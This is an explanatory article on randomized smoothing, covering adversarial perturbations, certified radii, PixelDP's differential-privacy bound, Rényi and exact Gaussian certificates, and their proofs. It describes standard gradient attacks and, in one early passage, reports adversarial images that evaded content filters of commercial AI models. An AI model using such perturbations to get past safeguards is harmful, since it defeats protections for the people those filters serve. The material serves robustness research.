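# Certified adversarial robustness from Gaussian noise, and its cost in clean accuracy

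## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and clean accuracy

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique for building a classifier whose answer at a given input provably stays the same under any sufficiently small change to that input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary neural network on each copy, and returns the most common class. The resulting classifier usually gets fewer unaltered inputs right than a network trained and run without noise. Most of the research concerns photographs, but the mathematics applies to anything that a list of numbers can represent.

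A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed set. Researchers usually build one by supervised learning, in which a program adjusts the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels on a training set. They then measure how often the network is right on a separate test set. The main benchmarks here are two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and trucks, with 10,000 pictures in its test set. ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger pictures, typically 224 by 224 pixels, so a method that needs a lot of computation per picture is harder to use on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

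A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue intensity, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. The picture is then a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and altering it adds a list of 3,072 differences, δ, to give x + δ.

An adversarial perturbation is a small δ that somebody has chosen to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Finding one takes little ingenuity. Training a network already requires the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) with respect to the weights, and much the same calculation yields the gradient with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks that Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) survey in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*,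 takes a single step uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true label and L is the loss. Each of the 3,072 numbers moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and brings the perturbation back within the permitted size after each one.

Undefended networks have almost no resistance to adversarial perturbations. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy from 92% to below 10%. Larger models are also vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent on publicly available image models to create adversarial images, then tested them on commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that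 disguised a person's identity or evaded content filters had success rates between 22% and 100% across six models.

### What counts as small

A proof about "small" perturbations needs a definition of size, and the literature mostly uses three. Each is a norm, a rule that turns the list δ into a single length:

- ℓ1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|, the sum of the absolute changes
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary Euclidean length
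- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change

For the frog image, d is 3,072. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under different norms. The rows below describe perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, each spread evenly over the numbers it changes, with more numbers changed in each successive row.

| Numbers changed | Change to each, in steps of 1/255 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
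| 1 | 127 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 13 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 3,072 | 2.3 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

An attacker with an ℓ2 allowance of 0.5 can change one colour value by half its range, or shift the whole picture by a couple of brightness steps, which nobody would notice. A guarantee in one norm implies only a weak guarantee in another. Experiments on CIFAR-10 often allow an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, and a perturbation that changes every colour value by that much has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside a guarantee that stops at 0.5.

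(All three norms are stand-ins for "looks the same to a person", and not especially good ones. Shift a photograph sideways by one pixel and it looks identical, yet the ℓ2 distance can be large.)

### Failed attacks and proofs

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which worked out the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise, divides defences into empirical and certified ones. An empirical defence has resisted the attacks tried on it so far. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the answer, so it also holds against future attacks within that bound.

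Researchers seek proofs of robustness because many empirical defences have been broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single machine learning conference. Seven appeared strong because of what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence left the network about as vulnerable as before but made its gradient less useful to attackers. Some defences put a step with no usable derivative in front of the network. Others chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded, or randomised the input so that a gradient from one random draw was misleading for the next. Athalye and his co-authors found a way round each of these obstacles. For example, they used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient of a step without a derivative, and they averaged the gradient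 over many draws for a randomised defence. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

An attacker who knows the noise distribution can average over the noise, so unpredictability alone does not protect a classifier.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with the particular defence in mind. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences whose inventors had attempted such tests. One empirical method, adversarial training, has held up much better. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In Athalye and colleagues' evaluation, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still had 47% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.031, though a better attack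 than the ones they ran could lower that figure. Failed attacks cannot establish that a network is robust, because that requires ruling out every perturbation in the permitted range.

Exact verification methods take a network, an input and a radius, and determine whether any perturbation within the radius changes the network's answer. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. When the permitted perturbations can make a unit's input either positive or negative, the verifier has to allow for both possibilities, so k such units have up to 2ᵏ combinations. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but not reliably enough to make exact verification practical for large networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had shown an exact method to work on networks with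 more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units), and that even networks of that size needed a form of training that limited what they could express.

Verifiers have improved since then, but running time is still the obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on six small convolutional networks trained with methods designed to make verification easier. The competition's winning verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. Widening the CIFAR-10 network raised timeouts from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but made no difference at 8/255. The competition also has a benchmark on an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of its checks let only one pixel vary.

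Conservative methods give up exactness for speed. A typical one computes, layer by layer, an outer bound on everything the network could output under the permitted perturbations, and issues a certificate if every output within the bound gives the same answer. If the bound is too loose, the method issues no certificate, even when the network is robust. According to Cohen and colleagues, none of these methods was feasible on ImageNet either as of 2019. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because its proof uses only the results of a vote and does not depend on the network's size or architecture.

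### Reading a certified accuracy curve

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. The certified radius R at an input is the perturbation size below which the classifier's prediction provably does not change. A prediction can have a certified radius whether or not it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image "frog" has an infinite certified radius at every input, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 10%.

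Certified accuracy measures correctness and robustness together. At radius r, it is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. A smoothed classifier may abstain when the sampled votes are too close to call, and an abstention counts as a failure. At r = 0, certified accuracy requires only a correct prediction, so it equals the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy.

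Here is an invented example for a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier, with radii in ℓ2:

| Radius r | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 78% | 61% | 44% | 27% | 14% | 0% |

The classifier labels 78 of every 100 unperturbed test pictures correctly. For 44 of those 78, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can make it wrong. The other 34 have certificates that fall short of 0.5, so an attacker might be able to flip some or none of them with a perturbation of that size. The curve is therefore a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against all attacks, whereas a test with one particular attack (such as the 47% above) gives only an upper bound.

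The curve cannot rise, because any picture that counts at a large radius also counts at every smaller one. It drops suddenly after 0.95 because a finite sample of noisy copies can certify only a limited radius, even when all the votes agree. The curves that Cohen and colleagues measured all end in a similar drop.

Adding more noise generally increases the radius at which certified accuracy drops sharply, but it lowers clean accuracy. One ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Another, trained with four times the noise, had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3.0, but its clean accuracy was only 44%.

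### Voting over noisy copies

The noise is usually Gaussian, drawn independently for each of the 3,072 numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The main alternative is Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially with the absolute size of the draw, giving it a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The density of a Gaussian noise vector depends only on its ℓ2 length, and that of a Laplace vector only on its ℓ1 length. Each kind of noise most naturally gives guarantees in the corresponding norm.

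Write f for the base classifier, the ordinary network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under noise:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

Suppose f labels 83% of all noisy copies of the frog picture "frog", with σ = 0.25. The noise on a typical copy has an ℓ2 length of about 14, much larger than any perturbation of interest. An attacker then shifts the picture by some δ of length 0.1. The noisy copies shift by the same amount, but their standard deviation along δ is 0.25, so the distributions before and after the shift overlap heavily. This limits how much the share of copies labelled "frog" can fall. By the bound of Cohen and colleagues, it can fall no lower than about 71%, for any classifier f that starts at 83%. "Frog" is guaranteed to keep its majority until the shift reaches about 0.24, which is the certified radius.

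Researchers used votes over noisy copies of an input as a defence before anyone had proved a guarantee for it. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, noticed that adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundary between classes, so that most points around an adversarial picture of a zero were still classified as zeros. They took an ordinarily trained network, drew points uniformly from a small hypercube around the input, and chose the majority class. They used the largest hypercube that did not reduce accuracy on a validation set of clean pictures. A strong family of attacks that had always succeeded against the undefended network now succeeded less than 7% of the time on CIFAR-10. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, then defeated this defence with an attack that looks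 for adversarial pictures whose neighbours are also misclassified, so that the vote gives the wrong class.

Liu and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, both in training and at prediction, and averaged the outputs of several runs. Under an attack that took the randomness into account, their defence kept 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best earlier defence fell to 48%. This result is better than Cao and Gong's, but like theirs, it measures accuracy against a known attack and does not prove robustness.

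Adding noise only during training is weaker still. It may make a network steadier, and several researchers had suggested it as a supplement to adversarial training or a replacement for it. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a network with noise only in training failed under milder attacks than one with noise in both training and prediction. But a single prediction at x places no limit on what the network predicts at x + δ. The certificate comes from the vote at prediction time. It holds for any base classifier, including one trained without noise, although such a network may label noisy pictures more or less at random, and then the certified radius is tiny or the winning class is wrong.

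## The first guarantee: noise and differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) used mathematics from data privacy to give the first proof that a noisy classifier resists every small perturbation, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Their method, PixelDP, was also the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, where one of its networks had a certified accuracy of 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. That radius is small, partly because the proof certifies much less robustness than the noise provides.

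### Hiding one record

A hospital that gives exact answers to statistical questions about its patients can reveal one patient's condition. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of asking how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two totals reveals X's status. Adding random noise to each answer obscures that difference. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (the journal version of a 2006 conference paper), defined a standard for how much noise is enough. Under this standard, called differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

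PixelDP uses a common relaxation with a second parameter, δ. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

The two databases are interchangeable, so the inequality holds in both directions. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output with a probability of 50% on one database has a probability between 45% and 55% on any neighbour.

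The records in the definition need not be people, and Dwork and colleagues point out that the definition also works with other measures of distance between datasets. Lecuyer and colleagues treat a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. Two pictures are neighbours if the norm of their difference is at most L. A classifier that is differentially private in this sense has nearly the same distribution of outputs on a picture as on any of its neighbours.

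(This is unrelated to protecting the people whose data went into training. A PixelDP network makes no promise about its training set.)

### From privacy to a certificate

Since δ is now a privacy parameter, α will denote the attacker's perturbation. A is a network with noise in it, and A_k(x) is its score for class k, between 0 and 1. The score can be the probability the network assigns to the class, or it can be 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others. In the second case, the expected score E(A_k(x)) is the class's share of the vote over noisy copies. Lecuyer and colleagues mostly used the first kind of score, but votes gave them higher certified accuracy. The final classifier returns the class with the highest expected score.

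Differential privacy limits the probabilities of events, and the proof needs a limit on averages. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of its tail probabilities:

E(A_k(x)) = ∫₀¹ P(A_k(x) > t) dt

For each t, "the score exceeds t" is a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies to it. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

E(A_k(x)) ≤ e^ε · E(A_k(x + α)) + δ

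for every α of norm at most L. Now let k be the top class at x and let i be any other class. Rearranging the inequality puts a floor under the top class's score after the attack:

E(A_k(x + α)) ≥ (E(A_k(x)) − δ) / e^ε

Exchanging x and x + α puts a ceiling on the rival's score:

E(A_i(x + α)) ≤ e^ε · E(A_i(x)) + δ

If the floor is above the ceiling for every rival, the prediction cannot change. Multiplying through by e^ε and collecting terms turns this into a condition on the scores at x alone:

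E(A_k(x)) > e^{2ε} · max_{i≠k} E(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, so the top score has to exceed 0.19 plus 7.39 times the runner-up's score. With only two classes, the top score has to reach just over 90%.

If the true expected scores satisfy the PixelDP condition, no perturbation of norm L or less changes the prediction. People in privacy work often think of δ as the probability that the protection fails, but a certificate with δ = 0.05 is not wrong 5% of the time. δ is the extra probability that a set of outputs can have beyond the factor e^ε. Scores are at most 1, so this extra probability can shift an expected score by at most δ, and the condition already allows for a shift of that size against the top class and in favour of its rival.

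Certificates do have a small failure probability in practice, because the expected scores of a large network can't be calculated exactly. Lecuyer and colleagues estimated them from a finite number of noisy runs. More runs can make the failure probability as small as desired, whatever the value of δ.

### How much noise, and where to put it

The proof assumes a differentially private network. To build one, Lecuyer and colleagues add noise at a single point in the network and match its size to what comes before it. Let h be the computation that precedes the noise. Its sensitivity is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input:

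Δ_{p,q} = max ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p

Here p is the norm that limits the attacker, and q is the norm that suits the noise. Either of two standard recipes then gives privacy against perturbations of size L:

- Laplace noise of scale b = Δ_{p,1} · L / ε gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy.
- Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ_{p,2} · L / ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, provided that ε is at most 1.

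Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^{−|z|/b} in each coordinate and a standard deviation of √2 · b. Lecuyer and colleagues used Laplace or Gaussian noise against ℓ1 attacks, and Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attacks.

By the triangle inequality, moving the centre of Laplace noise by α changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^{‖α‖₁/b}, so Laplace noise needs no δ. The ratio between two Gaussian densities with different centres grows without limit as one moves further out, so no finite ε covers every point, and δ has to account for the points where the ratio exceeds e^ε.

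For a given amount of noise, doubling L doubles ε. The certified radius of a picture is the largest L for which the condition on the scores holds.

The noise can be added to the image or at a later point in the network. Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm is also differentially private, as long as it does not use the original data again. The part of the network after the noise can therefore be arbitrary, provided no connection bypasses the noise.

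The simplest choice is to add the noise to the image, as in the frog example. Then h leaves its input unchanged, and both Δ_{1,1} and Δ_{2,2} equal 1.

The noise can also come after the first layer, which is usually linear, so its sensitivity is a standard matrix norm. For ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian noise, this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For ℓ1 attacks and Laplace noise, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column. Larger first-layer weights make a fixed amount of noise matter less, so unconstrained training would increase the weights, and with them the sensitivity, until the guarantee was void. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by rescaling or projecting the first layer's weights during training to keep the sensitivity at 1 or below.

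The noise can in principle be added deeper in the network, because the sensitivity of a chain of layers is at most the product of their individual sensitivities. But this bound becomes looser with each layer, and some common layers have no convenient bound, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early.

For ImageNet, they trained a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with noise added after its first convolution. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, an image classifier that Google had already trained, and then adjusted the classifier for 20,000 steps to suit its new input. This way, they didn't have to train a large ImageNet network from scratch.

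PixelDP needs only one layer of noise, as long as the noise is scaled to the sensitivity, whereas Liu and colleagues' empirical defence adds noise before every convolution.

### Laplace noise with votes of 0.9 and 0.1

Take Laplace noise of scale b in the image, and suppose that the top class gets 0.9 of the votes and the only other class gets 0.1. With δ = 0, the condition is 0.9 > e^{2ε} · 0.1, so ε has to be less than ½ ln 9. The sensitivity is 1, so L = bε, and the certified ℓ1 size is

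(b/2) · ln 9 ≈ 1.10b

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, b is about 0.18 and the certified size is about 0.19. An attacker who stays within that size can change a single colour value by 49 steps out of 255.

This certificate is smaller than it could be. At the limit, e^ε equals 3, so the top class's share can fall no lower than 0.9/3 = 0.3, and its rival's share can rise no higher than 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The two shares must add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.3. The proof allows for this impossible case because it bounds each share separately and doesn't require the votes lost by the top class to go to its rival.

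We can fix this by using only the ceiling and applying it to all the other classes together. They have 0.1 of the votes at x and at most 0.1 · e^ε after the attack, so the top class keeps its majority until e^ε reaches 5. That gives a certified size of b · ln 5 ≈ 1.61b, nearly 50% larger than before. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same floor for the top class at such sizes, and 1.61b matches the tight radius in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020).

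On real pictures, the two bounds give certified accuracies a few percentage points apart. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy pictures have a certified accuracy of 55.7% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 with PixelDP's bound and 60.4% with the tight one. At a radius of 2.0, PixelDP's bound gives 17.0% and the tight one gives 16.3%. The looser bound could not give the higher figure if both used the same votes, so some of the difference presumably comes from the networks or the sampling.

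### Why the Gaussian bound is looser still

Gaussian noise requires choosing two parameters, ε and δ. For votes of 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.94 and δ ≈ 0.07, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.39σ. The exact radius, which Cohen and colleagues derived the following year, is 1.28σ.

Most of this gap comes from the recipe for Gaussian noise, which privacy researchers had used for years. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found two sources of slack in it. The recipe's proof looks at the outputs that are more than e^ε times as likely on one database as on its neighbour, and requires their total probability to be at most δ. The definition is more lenient, since only the excess over the factor e^ε counts towards δ. The proof then replaces that total probability with a rough upper bound. Balle and Wang removed both approximations.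 For noise in the image, their exact condition is

Φ(L/2σ − εσ/L) − e^ε · Φ(−L/2σ − εσ/L) ≤ δ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The effect on the certificate is large. Set ε = 0, which the old recipe does not allow because it would demand infinite noise. PixelDP's condition on the scores becomes 0.9 > 0.1 + 2δ, so δ can be anything below 0.4. The exact condition becomes 2Φ(L/2σ) − 1 ≤ δ, and L can go up to 1.05σ. Replacing one formula, and leaving the rest of PixelDP's proof alone, raises the radius from 0.39σ to 1.05σ.

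The old recipe also applies only up to ε = 1, and Balle and Wang proved that its noise level, proportional to 1/ε, is too low once ε is large enough. This restriction on ε limits the radius PixelDP can certify with Gaussian noise to at most 0.57σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

### A tighter bound from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the pair (ε, δ) with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For an order s greater than 1, it is

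D_s(Q‖P) = 1/(s − 1) · ln E_{z∼P}[(Q(z)/P(z))^s]

It is zero when the distributions are the same, and a higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under Q than under P.

The proof compares two divergences. The first measures how far an attacker can move the distribution of noisy pictures. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length L, it is exactly sL²/(2σ²). Running a classifier on the pictures cannot increase this divergence, so the distribution of votes moves by no more than that amount.

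The other is how far the votes have to move before a different class can win. If the top two classes have shares p₁ and p₂, the smallest sufficient change makes them tie and rescales the remaining classes in proportion. Its divergence is

−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = (½(p₁^{1−s} + p₂^{1−s}))^{1/(1−s)}

The prediction is safe while the first amount is smaller than the second. Solving for L, and choosing the order that gives the best result, yields the certified radius:

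L = σ · max_{s>1} √(−(2/s) · ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M))

The tied votes form a valid probability distribution (0.5 each with two classes), so this argument avoids the impossible state in the Laplace example. The formula also doesn't cap the radius as the old recipe did, so the radius grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

| Votes for the two classes | PixelDP radius | Rényi radius |
|---|---|---|
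| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.14σ | 0.42σ |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.39σ | 1.03σ |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ |

For the frog picture, with σ = 0.25 and 83% of the votes, PixelDP's bound certifies a radius of 0.07 if the other votes all go to one class. The Rényi bound certifies 0.19, and the exact radius is 0.24.

With Laplace noise, letting the Rényi order go to infinity gives a certified ℓ1 size of −b · ln(1 − p₁ + p₂). For votes of p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this is again 1.61b, so the Rényi bound is tight in this case.

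The bound is not tight for Gaussian noise because of the step from noisy pictures to votes. A noisy picture carries graded evidence about whether the attacker has shifted it, since the ratio of the two Gaussian densities varies continuously from point to point. A class label keeps only a little of that evidence, so the votes differ by less than the pictures do, but the proof assumes they could differ by as much. Li and colleagues noticed that real attacks did less damage than their bound allowed, and suggested that either the bound was loose or stronger attacks were still to come. The exact radius showed that the looseness of the bound explained at least part of the gap.

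Divergences are still useful when the noise is too complicated for an exact analysis. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses a related family of divergences against attackers who tamper with the training data, a setting where the density ratio is usually intractable.

For plain Gaussian noise, the privacy approach can also be made exact. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh, Lecuyer and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single pair (ε, δ) with a curve. The curve describes the limits of statistical tests for whether an attacker has shifted a picture, based on one noisy copy. For each rate of false alarms, it gives the lowest rate of missed attacks that any such test could achieve. The paper used the curve to recover the exact radius that Cohen and colleagues had found in 2019 by analysing the test directly.

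## The exact certified radius for Gaussian noise

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing protects the prediction at x against every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that the base classifier f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the probability that it returns the runner-up. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. For the three two-class votes compared earlier, this radius is more than a fifth larger than the Rényi radius. It is also the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B without knowing more about f.

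The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, and f can make random choices. The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which allows for the error in estimates from a finite sample.

The other classes share the remaining probability, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. The normal curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula becomes

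R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Cohen and colleagues use this simpler version in their experiments. On their networks, most of the votes that didn't go to the winner went to a single runner-up, so the simplification reduced the certified radius only slightly. The reduction is larger when those votes are spread across several classes. If the winner has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 20%, the simpler formula certifies nothing, because p_A is below one half, while the full formula certifies a radius of 0.36σ.

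| p_A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, in units of σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Radius when σ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The radius has no upper limit, but it grows slowly once p_A is high. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the total probability of the other classes by nine tenths but adds only 0.76σ to the radius. An infinite radius requires p_A = 1, and because Gaussian noise can reach every point, f would then have to return the same class almost everywhere.

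Increasing σ enlarges the radius only if p_A does not fall too far. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if p_A stayed the same, but the added noise hides more of the image. If p_A drops to 0.75, the radius is only about 0.67, and if it drops below about 0.74, the radius is smaller than it was at σ = 0.5.

### The worst classifier with the same votes

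The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B, where the smoothed classifier predicts A at x. For a fixed perturbation δ, let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. We know f labels X as A with probability p_A, and we want to show that it labels Y as A with probability above one half.

Because the decision regions of a large network are too complicated to examine, the proof uses the worst case among all functions that label X as A with probability p_A. This is the function least likely to return A under noise centered at x + δ. If A still has a majority under that function, it also has one under f.

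Let μ_X(z) and μ_Y(z) be the probability densities of X and Y at a point z. Labelling a tiny region around z as A increases the probability of A at x in proportion to μ_X(z), and the probability of A at x + δ in proportion to μ_Y(z). The worst function must give A a total probability of p_A at x while keeping its probability at x + δ as low as possible. It should therefore label points as A in increasing order of the ratio μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) until the total probability at x reaches p_A.

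*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relates this to the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag with the items that offer the most value for their weight and may cut the last item to fit. Cutting is sometimes necessary with discrete noise, such as random word substitutions in a text, because many noisy copies can have the same ratio. With Gaussian noise, the ratio varies continuously, so a cutoff alone can always match p_A exactly.

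The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, proves that no other order does better. Let S be the set of points where μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) ≤ t, with the cutoff t chosen so that X falls in S with probability p_A. Take any competing function, and let h(z) be the probability that it labels z as A. Compared with S, the competitor gains votes at x + δ outside S and gives up votes inside S:

P(competitor labels Y as A) − P(Y ∈ S) = ∫_{outside S} h(z) μ_Y(z) dz − ∫_S (1 − h(z)) μ_Y(z) dz

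Outside S, μ_Y is greater than t · μ_X. Inside S, it is at most t · μ_X. Replacing μ_Y with t · μ_X in both integrals can therefore only lower the right-hand side, which leaves

t · [P(competitor labels X as A) − P(X ∈ S)]

Both probabilities in the brackets are p_A, so this is zero. The competitor gets at least as many votes for A at x + δ as S does.

The lemma also gives the best test for whether an attacker has shifted a picture, the kind of test that Lyu and colleagues used. This test flags z as shifted when μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) is above a cutoff, so the worst classifier returns B for exactly the inputs the test flags.

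### Why the worst case is a half-space

For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the densities is

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

where δ·(z − x) is the dot product. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the other 3,071 directions cancel out. The points below any cutoff therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

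Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to contain a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, its boundary has to be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attacker moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. That leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖, so A's share becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which completes the proof. The certified radius is the distance from x to the boundary of the worst half-space.

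In the frog example, σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.83, so the boundary is about 0.24 away. A shift of 0.1 toward it leaves a distance of 0.14, or 0.55 standard deviations, and Φ(0.55) gives the 71% mentioned earlier. The worst half-space changes with the direction of attack, but the bound depends only on the length of δ, so one estimate of p_A at x covers every direction.

With more than two classes, the same argument gives an upper bound on each rival's share after the attack, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The prediction is safe as long as the lower bound on A's share is above this upper bound, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula. The upper bound comes from a second half-space, which lies beyond x in the direction of δ. The two half-spaces don't overlap if p_A + p_B ≤ 1, so a single classifier can reach both bounds at once, which was impossible with PixelDP's bounds in the Laplace example.

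### Shares of all the noisy copies

The lemma bounds the probability that noise lands in a fixed set, so p_A has to be a share of all the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show the problem with discarding some copies, such as those the network classifies with low confidence, and counting votes only among the rest. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, that class has only 9% of all the copies.

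Their counterexample has a single number as its input and σ = 1. A filter keeps only the noisy copies below −1, which f labels 0, and those above 1, which f labels 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes that count. Putting 0.576 into the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the set-up is symmetric around 0, so the winning label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using shares of all the copies instead gives

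½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1

which is exactly right. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside wrongly computed radii for a released confidence filter, in a case study of a system called AuditVotes.

The mistake arises because the fraction of copies that survive the filter changes as the input moves. The substitution is still valid if the filter keeps a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Processing each noisy copy without discarding any doesn't cause this mistake. For example, a program that removes noise from each copy before passing it to the network counts as part of f.

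### A second proof, from the slope of the smoothed score

Another proof limits how fast the votes can change as the input moves. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L · d. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to a given class. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) first proves that p is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, for any f.

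This immediately gives a certificate, but a weak one. Even when the winner has every vote, the radius is only 0.63σ. Because a share can't be negative, the constant can be halved, so the share falls at a rate of at most 0.40/σ. The radius can then be at most 1.25σ, the distance over which a share falling at that rate drops from 1 to one half.

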